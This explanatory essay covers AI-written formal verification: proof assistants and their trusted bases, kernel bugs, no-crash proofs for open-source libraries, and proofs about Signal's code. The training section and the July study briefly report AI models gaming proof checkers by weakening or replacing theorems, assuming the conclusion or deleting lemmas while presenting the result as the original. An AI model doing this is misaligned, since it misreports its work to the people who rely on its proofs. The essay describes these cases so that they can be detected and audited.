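# Formal verification and proof-based AI safety as beneficiaries of AI progress in mathematics and coding

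## What formal verification is and why AI might make it common

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. Researchers have verified a C compiler, the core of an operating system and several cryptographic libraries this way, with a computer checking every step. The proofs took years of expert labour, and for most of the field's history hardly anyone outside research paid for such proofs.

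AI models can now write many such proofs, which has raised two hopes. The nearer one is that the software everybody depends on, from compression libraries to messaging apps, will come with proofs that rule out whole classes of failure and attack. The more ambitious one is that engineers will be able to give AI systems themselves safety guarantees that an outsider can check. Both depend on what a proof about a program establishes, which a very small program can illustrate.

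### An average that comes out wrong

Suppose a program averages two whole numbers, a and b, by computing (a+b)/2. The processor stores each number in eight bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255. A sum above 255 wraps around, meaning that the processor keeps only what remains after subtracting 256. For a = 100 and b = 200, the true sum is 300, so the processor keeps 44 and the program returns 22 instead of 150.

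A specification for this program could require that, for all whole numbers a and b from 0 to 255 with a at most b, the program returns their average in ordinary arithmetic, rounded down. Whoever calls the program must ensure that a is at most b, which is the precondition, and the program must then return the required result, which is the postcondition. For 100 and 200, which meet the precondition, the program returns 22, so (a+b)/2 does not meet the specification, and no valid proof that it does can exist.

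The formula a+(b−a)/2 gives the same average on paper and never wraps round. The proof takes three steps:

1. Since a is at most b and b is at most 255, the difference b−a lies between 0 and 255. The subtraction does not wrap.
2. Half of that difference, rounded down, is no larger than the difference itself. Adding it to a therefore gives at most a+(b−a), which is b, and b is at most 255. The addition does not wrap either.
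3. Without wrapping, the program computes what ordinary arithmetic computes. Adding the whole number a before or after rounding down makes no difference, so the result is (2a+b−a)/2 rounded down, which is (a+b)/2 rounded down.

For 100 and 200, the program returns 100+50, or 150. Without the precondition, step 1 of the argument fails and the program can return the wrong answer. For a = 200 and b = 100, the difference wraps round to 156, half of that is 78, and 200+78 wraps round to 22 again.

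Testing, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, might also have caught the original error. There are only 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, so a computer can try them all. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to try, and the faulty formula fails only when the sum reaches 2⁶⁴, so it would pass tests that use everyday numbers. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs, but it usually checks for crashes, which a wrong average does not cause. The same proof works for 64-bit numbers, with 2⁶⁴−1 in place of 255.

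A proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the specification had required only that the result never exceed b, the faulty program would have met it, and a computer would have confirmed the proof.

### What a checked proof rests on

Proofs about real programs run to thousands of lines, too many to check by eye, so people write them in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. They state definitions and theorems in this software, and it checks each proof mechanically. A small program called the kernel, unrelated to an operating system's kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that trusting a result proved in Lean means trusting only the kernel. A proof can therefore come from any source, even an unreliable AI model, because the kernel will reject it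 if it is invalid.

The kernel checks proofs about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the processor or the surroundings. In the averaging example, the rule that sums above 255 lose 256 is a formal model of the processor. If a real chip behaved differently, the proof would still be valid, but the average could be wrong. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the specification, the formal model, the proof checker and usually the software that turns the verified program into code a machine can run.

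An experiment from April 2026 shows how errors in the trusted base can affect a verified program. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and had proved among other things that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then tested the code, with the theorems and documentation removed, in more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program relies on and every Lean proof assumes is correct. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. When n was near the 64-bit maximum, the sum wrapped round to about 23, as in the averaging error, and the program then read a vast amount of data into a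 tiny space. The agent also found that a malformed archive could crash the program through a file-reading component that had not been verified.

Kernels can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' post-mortem, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a reduced version of the bug. The bug would have let a malicious author prove any theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a short, nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it, made possible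 by a string-handling bug outside the kernel.

Lean's developers have responded with layers of checking. Their strictest tool, comparator, compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. Comparator did not stop the July bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in another checker. Still, once someone finds an error like this, it has a definite fix that benefits everyone. A wrong specification is harder to catch because no checker can help. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, in the manual's words, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

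### Why proofs make good training material

Much of the recent progress in AI models comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. The check must be fast enough to run millions of times and hard to fool. No such check exists for essays. The usual check for ordinary code is a set of tests, but code can pass those and still be wrong on every input they leave out. A test suite of small numbers would reward (a+b)/2 as highly as the correct formula, while a proof checker would not. Except for rare bugs like the one in July, a proof checker rejects false proofs, however plausible they look.

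A model learns little from a pass-or-fail result when every attempt fails, but proof tools can give more detailed feedback. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes training in which Lean scores each tactic (an individual command in a proof) as well as the whole proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used languages such as Dafny, in which an automatic verifier splits a program's specification into many small obligations and tries to prove each one. They rewarded a model for the share of obligations it met. On held-out Dafny tasks that required writing both the program and its proof, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward under the same settings.

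The reward does not depend on whether the theorem was the right one. A model rewarded for satisfying a checker can replace a hard statement with a weaker one that is easier to prove. It can loosen the postcondition, tighten the precondition to exclude difficult inputs, or assume the conclusion. *QED* (2026), on AI proofs of open mathematical problems, reports models changing a quantifier or proving a special case and presenting the result as the original theorem. Ma and colleagues therefore fixed the specification in advance and let a separate audit overrule the verifier. A complete honest proof scored between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial one scored between 0 and 1. A program with an altered specification scored at most 0, and one that assumed what it should have proved scored −2 or lower.

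The audit works because a correct specification already exists to compare against. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at meeting specifications but none at writing them, so there is reason to expect it to improve faster at proof than at specification.

An AI model can prove every program it writes and still fail to repair the software those programs describe. On a second set of tasks, drawn from real Python projects, the trained model wrote and proved every held-out program, each a formal model of how the repaired software should behave. When it also had to repair the projects' actual code, 72.5% of its repairs passed the projects' own tests, up from 59.6% before training.

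### How far the skill has come

The early landmark was AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Its training data came from autoformalization, in which AI turns ordinary language or code into formal statements. This produced 80 million statements (Nature Asia, 2025), and AlphaProof learned to find proofs for them through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof was a specialist system, and general-purpose models that also write ordinary software have since overtaken it.

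Two reports by verification experts, a few months apart, show the change. In 2025 Mike Dodds of the company Galois had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, formalize a paper on concurrent programs that he had co-written in 2009. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls it astonishing that this worked at all, but estimates that doing the job by hand would have been quicker. The rare conceptual mistakes caused the most trouble, because they triggered no error message and the agent kept building on them. By February 2026 a later model had written a 7,800-line Rocq proof about part of a compiler in about four days. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by one of the compiler's developers, reports that a similar proof had taken several months by hand. The human assigned the model its tasks and gave hints in English when it got stuck, but wrote no proof code.

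In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat asserted around 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ+bⁿ=cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step a human author would skip. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a community project to formalize the theorem in 2024, and its members expected to need years. Claude took 11 days, with dozens of agents writing 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics they built on. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

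The only mathematical input from humans was an occasional instruction about what to do next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. The effort succeeded once they moved to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Lean accepted the proof with only its three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and noted that the proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize.

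This result is limited evidence about software for two reasons. Claude was following a published human proof, and mathematicians had long agreed on the statement, which fits on one line. Programs seldom come with a specification that is so short and already agreed on. In the tasks that Ma and colleagues drew from real Python projects, the median specification was 117 lines long.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) covers work closer to everyday verification. Kan, Kan and Ertel deleted the proofs from existing libraries, kept the statements, and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to prove each lemma (an intermediate theorem) again. Claude Code had no access to the internet or the project's history. After each failure it received the error message and the goal it still had to prove, and it could retry up to 30 times. The main target was Iris, a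 Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, where a single lemma can take an expert days. The other targets were proofs about Rust's standard libraries, a library on regular languages called reglang, and an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean.

| Target | Lemmas attempted | Proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries on one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
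| Iris core (Rocq) | 4,257 | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust libraries (Rocq) | 217 | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang (Rocq) | 318 | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Iris translation (Lean) | 72 | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Earlier automatic systems for Rocq had proved about 12% to 48% of the theorems in different benchmarks. The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, and nobody intervened after starting it.

The model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues respond that its proofs differ from the published ones except in trivial cases, and that the 72 Lean lemmas had never been proved in Lean. The second point is weakened by the fact that Rocq proofs of the same mathematics existed. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It describes a new Rocq agent tested on samples from other collections. The agent proved 90.3% of the theorems in one and 95.8% in another, and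 over 90% in a project published after the underlying model's release. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex did about as well on the samples where Zhou and colleagues compared them, but cost more. For unfamiliar material, a rate somewhat above 90% is probably a safer expectation than a perfect score, and it is still far beyond what was possible two years earlier.

In the July study, human experts had already done a large part of the work by writing the definitions, choosing the statements and breaking the theory into lemmas of manageable size. In Dodds's project, more than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, and no proof can certify that a definition is the intended one. A proof checker alone was also not enough, because an agent that could edit the file freely could pass the check by removing or weakening the lemma it was supposed to prove. The researchers had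 to add a check that the original statement was still there.

### The hopeful argument

Two widely read essays predicted from this progress that AI would make formal verification common. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann published the first in December 2025, and de Moura published the second in February 2026. De Moura has a stake in the prediction because he is Lean's creator and chief architect. For AI safety, the argument requires five steps.

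1. AI becomes good at writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thought that a specialist still had to guide the process but that full automation within a few years was easy to imagine. Proof, in his view, is one of the best uses for language models, because it does not matter if they make things up: the checker throws out the nonsense and the model tries again. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, pointed to the Lean version of zlib, which a general-purpose model had produced without special training in theorem proving.

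2. The cost of proof was the main thing holding verification back. Kleppmann puts this in economic terms. For most software, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, and he cites seL4, a small operating system core whose proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. If proof becomes vastly cheaper, the comparison comes out the other way for far more programs. Demand should rise as well, since somebody has to vouch for the code that AI now produces faster than people can read it.

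3. People, with or without AI, can supply the right specifications. Both men expect this to become the central work of software engineering. Kleppmann thinks that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof, and that AI can help translate between formal and ordinary language, at a risk of lost subtleties that he considers manageable. De Moura offers a shortcut: write a slow program so simple that it is obviously correct, let AI write a fast one, and have it prove that the two always agree. For the averaging program, the slow version could do its sums with numbers too large to wrap round. The shortcut is less help where no simple program captures what people want, and de Moura grants that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor involves choices about values.

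4. Organizations install the verified systems. De Moura imagines engineers rebuilding the software that everything else stands on, beginning with cryptography, basic libraries, databases and compilers, and giving it away with its proofs. Developers would then pick verified components as readily as they pick open-source ones today. Kleppmann suspects that culture will soon be a tighter limit than technology. He also mentions a reason why cheap proofs might go unused: the users of faulty software bear much of the cost of its bugs, so its makers have less cause to pay for removing them.

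5. All of this happens in time. Neither essay sets a date. Kleppmann writes of the foreseeable future, and de Moura treats the verified stack as a matter of when. For safety the date matters a great deal, because progress in coding also helps attackers find flaws in the unverified software that the world runs on now. It speeds up AI research too, and could bring much more powerful systems before anyone has worked out what to prove about them.

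Each step depends on the ones before it, so strong evidence for the first does not make up for a failure at a later one. Real cases can test each step. Proofs about open-source libraries and Signal's compiled code are evidence about what people gain when proofs become easy to produce. Experiments with AI-written specifications bear on the third step, and the record of seL4 bears on the fourth. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and for monitoring treaties would extend all the steps from ordinary programs to AI systems and the machines that run them. The pace of AI-driven attacks and automated research determines how soon this work must be done.

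## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

Most of the software people depend on already exists, and its developers never planned to prove anything about it. Proofs that take little work to produce can make that software safer soon only if they work on the code as it stands. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on October 22, describes an attempt to do this. Working with Theorem, a formal verification company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

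### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has continuously fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. To use it, developers write entry points, short functions that take an arbitrary string of bytes and pass it to some part of their library. The fuzzer calls an entry point repeatedly with semi-random bytes and records any crash. For cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, an entry point can pass the bytes to the parser as if they were JSON text.

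An entry point already contains most of a specification. Its author expects the library to survive whatever bytes arrive, and the fuzzer checks this for a sample of inputs. Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove it for all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes and the Russian technology site OpenNET, in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describe a procedure with four steps:

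1. Compile the entry point, the library and everything else they need into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a small and simple set of instructions.
2. State a theorem about a formal model of that processor and of a Linux process. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers themselves wrote into the code).
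3. Have Claude write a proof that Rocq's kernel accepts.
4. If a real bug makes the theorem false, have Claude patch the bug and go on to prove the theorem for the repaired program.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. A made-up example shows how one argument can cover every input and how a bug makes that argument fail. Suppose a program treats the first byte of its input as a length n, then copies the next n bytes into a buffer with 64 slots, numbered 0 to 63. The copying loop runs i from 0 to n−1, each time writing byte i+1 of the input to slot i.

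The prover has to show that every write lands inside the buffer, which means that i never exceeds 63. Inside the loop i is less than n, but n can be any byte value up to 255, so the proof fails because the claim is false. If the input is 65 followed by 65 more bytes, the program writes to slot 64, just past the end of the buffer. The prover also has to show that every read lands inside the input, and this is false if the input is empty or if fewer than n bytes follow the first.

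A patch could make the program stop when the input is empty, when n is above 64, or when fewer than n bytes follow the first. Every write is then safe, because i is less than n and n is at most 64, so i is at most 63. Every read is safe too, because the program reads at most n bytes after the first and the patch ensures that they exist. This proof depends only on the relation between i, n and the length of the input, so it holds whatever the bytes are and however many there are.

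The study's theorems cover the complete program as the processor runs it, which is an advantage over many earlier proofs. A proof about a whole compiled program must account for any errors the compiler introduces. It must also account for errors in supporting code like the Lean runtime, which was the source of the memory error in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The proof still depends on the models of the processor and Linux, and on Rocq's kernel.

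### The bugs that blocked the proofs

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points. In the process, according to OpenNET, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Anthropic notes that some had gone undetected for years. One of the errors was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made libexpat write past the end of a buffer, as in the example above. The flaw is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132.

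Another flaw, in a decompressor, appears only when the input reaches about 20 MB. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because they depend on speed, often running a program thousands of times a second. A proof like the one about the copying loop is no harder for an input of 20 MB than for one of 20 bytes.

The researchers also planted seven bugs in code to compare the two methods, and random testing missed five of them. A program with such a bug has no valid no-crash proof, but Claude may still fail to find the bug, because a proof attempt can also stall when the theorem is true but difficult. Seven bugs are too few to give a reliable rate, and whoever chooses them can make them easy or hard for random testing to find. The hundreds of real errors are stronger evidence because they had survived testing in OSS-Fuzz projects, which are among the most heavily tested open-source software.

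The errors in the total vary widely in severity. A failed assertion usually just stops the program, while a write past the end of a buffer can let an attacker take control of it. The number of errors an attacker could exploit is therefore probably well below the total.

When Claude patched a library, the proof applied to the patched version. Users don't benefit until they receive a new version containing the patch, which the maintainers must first accept. Maintainers already have many AI-found flaws to deal with. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, of which people had managed to review about 6,000.

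### Two proofs about correct results

A program can meet the no-crash specification and still be useless, such as a decompressor that returns an empty file for every input. OpenNET describes two further parts of the study that dealt with whether programs give the right results.

In the first, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux operating system conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. The standard fixes the layout of a compressed file, including a checksum of the original data that a decompressor must verify, so the decompressor that always returns an empty file would not conform. Unlike the Lean version of zlib, Linux's zlib is C code that people wrote long ago without verification in mind, and Linux machines already run it.

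RFC 1950 is written in English, so somebody has to translate it into formal statements before a proof can begin. Rocq cannot detect a mistake in that translation. The risk is smaller than for most software, because the standard is short and precise and many independent programs already follow it.

According to *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, and in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, does. For the second part of the study, Claude wrote a new interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust. Claude then proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour, using Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against specifications with the help of an automatic solver.

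The proof does not show that the formal specification matches the real CPython. To check that, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. These tests provide evidence that the specification is accurate, and the proof covers programs that nobody ran, but both could miss an error in how the specification describes a rarely used feature.

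Andrews and Zhang took a more laborious approach to the same problem. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November 9, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered 16% of CPython. A faithful copy has the same bugs as the original, but proving something about a function requires working out what it does in every odd case, which led to 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

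### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs for the 123 libraries total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), though Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. The 180 million figure gives an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

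The ratio of proof to code is far higher when measured against the code that people wrote. One cJSON entry point involves 391 lines of C, and its proof has about 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 per line of C. For seL4, the small operating system core that experts verified by hand, the ratio was roughly 20 to one.

Much of this difference probably comes from code that the C line count leaves out. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a proof of 630,000 lines would cover about 19,000 instructions, or nearly 50 for each of the 391 lines of C. Compilers usually turn a line of C into only a handful of instructions, so most of the machine code must come from elsewhere, most likely the standard C library, which does routine jobs such as reserving memory. The compiled program contains its own copy of that library code, so the proof has to cover it even though the 391 lines do not include it.

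Proofs about machine code also need more argument per step. When a C program writes to slot i of a buffer, a proof tool for C can often assume that n and i keep their values. In machine code, n, i, the buffer and the address where the program should continue afterwards are all numbers in registers or memory, so after each write the proof has to show that only the buffer changed. Experts who write such proofs by hand look for general lemmas to shorten them, because their time is expensive, but an AI model can repeat the argument for every write.

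Nobody has to read the finished proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that a proof's length matters little for trust. People can examine the proof checker and the processor model once and reuse them for every later program, and each theorem's statement is far shorter than its proof. This suits the no-crash theorems particularly well because their statement is nearly the same for every library.

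Longer proofs cost more because AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. If a line of proof takes ten tokens and Claude writes every line itself rather than generating some with scripts, writing out the cJSON proof once takes about 6.3 million tokens. Failed attempts use more tokens, as does reading files and error messages. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, used fewer tokens per proof than Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, so proofs of this kind became cheaper within about two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as an upgrade with gains in coding and mathematical reasoning.

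Part of the work has to be repeated whenever the software changes, because each theorem is about one file of machine code. If a maintainer fixes a line or switches to a newer compiler, instructions can move to other addresses and values to other registers, and the old proof may no longer apply. Claude would then have to repair the proof or write a new one for each release. This is much more practical with a model that works for a few weeks than with experts who need years, but the price per proof determines which projects can afford to keep their proofs current.

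The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years somewhat overstates Claude's achievement. The seL4 team had to write a specification and prove that their code meets it, a much stronger property than not crashing. Anthropic and Theorem could start from entry points that developers had already written and from the expectation that a program should not crash, which applies to any library. Their results are strong evidence that AI can produce proofs about existing software at scale, but much weaker evidence that people can supply the right specifications, because people had to specify so little for the no-crash theorems.

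### What the theorems leave out

The guarantee covers only what an entry point does. If an entry point calls only cJSON's parser, the proof does not cover the functions that edit JSON data afterwards. It also does not cover applications that call the parser with settings the entry point never uses. Calling any of the 123 libraries as a whole "formally verified" would therefore be misleading. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, complains that people use that phrase to mean many different things, and is not reassured when a company says it has verified its system.

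The model of the surroundings is also simpler than most real computers. As EconoTimes explains, it describes a single-threaded program with static linking and a fixed memory budget. Each of these conditions excludes something that can go wrong in practice:

- A single-threaded program does one thing at a time. When several threads run at once, one can change a piece of memory while another is using it.
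- With static linking, the program file contains all the library code it needs. Most programs on an ordinary Linux system use dynamic linking, which means that they load separately installed libraries when they start. The installed version may differ from the one in the proof.
- With a fixed memory budget, the program has a known amount of memory to work with. On a real machine it competes with other programs, so a request for memory can fail at a point where it would succeed in the model.

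OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover hardware that misbehaves.

The choice of processor is probably the most important of these restrictions, since few of the computers that run these libraries have RISC-V chips. A proof about RISC-V code doesn't prove anything about the code compiled from the same library for an Intel processor. But most memory errors, like the missing length check in the copying loop, are in the source code and would appear on any processor. Once Claude has removed every such error from the RISC-V version, the Intel version is very likely safer too. The exceptions are compiler bugs and errors in code written for one type of processor, such as routines hand-tuned for speed.

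The no-crash theorems do not cover logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, and no amount of work on processors would change that. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login system that accepts any password can run without crashing. To rule out that bug, someone has to specify who may log in, and the specification will be different for every system.

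Claude also failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for them. The 239 entry points it did prove may well be easier than the rest, and a success rate for open-source code in general would have to include the failures. The study covers only a small part of the more than 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests.

Anthropic has invited others to check the results. According to EconoTimes, the company is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. Anyone can run those proofs through Rocq and look for errors in the models and theorem statements. EconoTimes does not list the proofs for libraries that Claude had to patch, so for now those are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic may be holding them back because a patched program and its proof would show attackers where the unpatched version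 is weak.

### The same approach on an ordinary PC

Eight days after the study appeared, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. They had begun the project in mid-September. According to Leip, the company knows of no earlier published machine-checked proof that follows a Linux process from start to finish as it runs an x86 program statically linked with glibc. Glibc is the standard C library on most Linux systems. Anthropic and Theorem had used musl, a smaller and simpler alternative.

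Glibc and musl differ greatly even on simple tasks. Before a program reaches its main function, the C library prepares the process. Glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase as musl on RISC-V. One function glibc uses here is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. Musl's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. Glibc contains several versions and picks one to suit the processor. The version in the proof has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and uses special instructions that process many bytes at once.

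Zellic and V12 built their model in Lean. Their main theorem covers every run of one small program until it exits, including its use of memory and its input and output. If a run reaches main, it ends in the specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck before main, but limits what it may do in that case, such as what it may output. Zellic and V12 therefore did not prove that the program always gets through its start-up, which was part of what Anthropic and Theorem proved.

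| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
| C library | musl | glibc |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Programs | 239 entry points in 123 existing libraries | A research preview, with one main theorem about full runs of a program |
| Main guarantee | Normal exit for every input under 64 MB | A specified ending for every run that reaches main |
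| Threads and linking | Single thread, static linking | Single thread, static linking |

The x86 theorem also makes narrower assumptions about the machine. The processor must match the one in the developers' own test system, because on another chip glibc might choose a different version of strcmp, which the proof would not cover. The theorem further assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Zellic and V12's proof is thus about code closer to what people actually run, but it covers far less code. They say they aim to build a framework that makes further proofs quicker. If it works, the model and the lemmas about glibc's start-up will be reusable for many programs, and the next proof should take much less work than the first.

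Other projects suggest that the restriction to one processor is mainly a matter of effort. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by AI models, runs on six types of processor, including x86, ARM and RISC-V. Its developers specified the algorithms and processors in Lean, and for each algorithm on each processor they have a proof that the machine-level code computes the right result. The code also has to be constant-time, so that its running time reveals nothing about secret keys. This was easier than verifying an existing library because cryptographic algorithms have exact mathematical definitions and the developers could have the code written with the proof in mind. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers verified Signal's existing code for ARM, the processor type in most phones, without a simple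 specification to work from.

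## Proving security properties of Signal's compiled code

A messaging app can run for years without crashing and still let a stranger read every message. To rule that out, someone has to specify what an attacker must not be able to do, then prove that the code prevents it even when the attacker controls the network. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind published such proofs for the compiled code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. DeepMind produced them with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents. WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger use variants of the same protocol, according to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*.

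### How Signal keeps a conversation secret

Signal's servers pass on every message, so the protocol has to be secure even if someone hostile runs them. Two phones must therefore agree on a secret while an eavesdropper reads everything they send. The usual method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which small numbers can illustrate. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks a secret number, 6, and sends Bob the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. Bob picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then computes the remainder of 19⁶ and Bob the remainder of 8¹⁵, and both get 2, which is their shared secret.

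The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret numbers to get to 2 in the same way. Trying every possibility takes seconds with numbers this small, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to find a secret number when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Signal uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, but the principle is the same. A large quantum computer could recover the secret numbers, if one is ever built.

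Signal's handshake, PQXDH, has to cope with Bob's phone being switched off when Alice first writes to him. His phone therefore leaves some public keys on the server in advance. One is his long-term identity key, and he replaces the others regularly. Alice's phone then takes four steps:

1. It downloads Bob's keys and checks the signatures that his identity key has put on the most important of them.
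2. It performs several Diffie–Hellman exchanges between her keys and his.
3. It sends Bob one more secret using a post-quantum method, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.
4. It mixes all the results into a single shared secret.

Bob's phone can compute the same secret when it comes back online.

If the phones encrypted the whole conversation with that one secret, a thief who obtained it could read everything. Signal's ratchet therefore keeps changing the keys. For each message, the phone feeds its current chain key into a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. This produces a key for that message and the next chain key, and the phone deletes the old chain key. Someone who steals the chain key after message 50 can work out the keys for message 51 onward, but not for the first 50. To stop the thief from reading later messages, the phones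 also attach fresh Diffie–Hellman keys to their messages and mix the resulting shared secrets into the chain. These two mechanisms make up the Double Ratchet. The newer Triple Ratchet adds a third, which regularly mixes in post-quantum secrets.

DeepMind's proofs cover four properties of this design:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the shared secret that the handshake produces.
- Authentication: if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone sent exactly that message.
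- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a thief has copied the keys and lost access to the phone, later messages become secret again once the phones have mixed in a fresh secret. This fails if the thief uses the stolen keys to interfere with that exchange.

### Human-reviewed statements and AI-written proofs

Cryptographers had proved such properties before, but mostly about the protocol's design. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues did this for Signal in 2016 (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security*, 2026). Even when the design is proved secure, a programmer can leave out a check that it requires. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.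 An earlier doctoral thesis (Nasrabadi, 2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework that verifies security properties directly on the ARM and RISC-V machine code of protocol implementations.

The DeepMind team compiled libsignal version 0.105.4 and the library for the post-quantum ratchet using the standard Rust compiler. They linked both into a small command-line program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proofs cover about 560 KB of that program, or 140,000 machine instructions.

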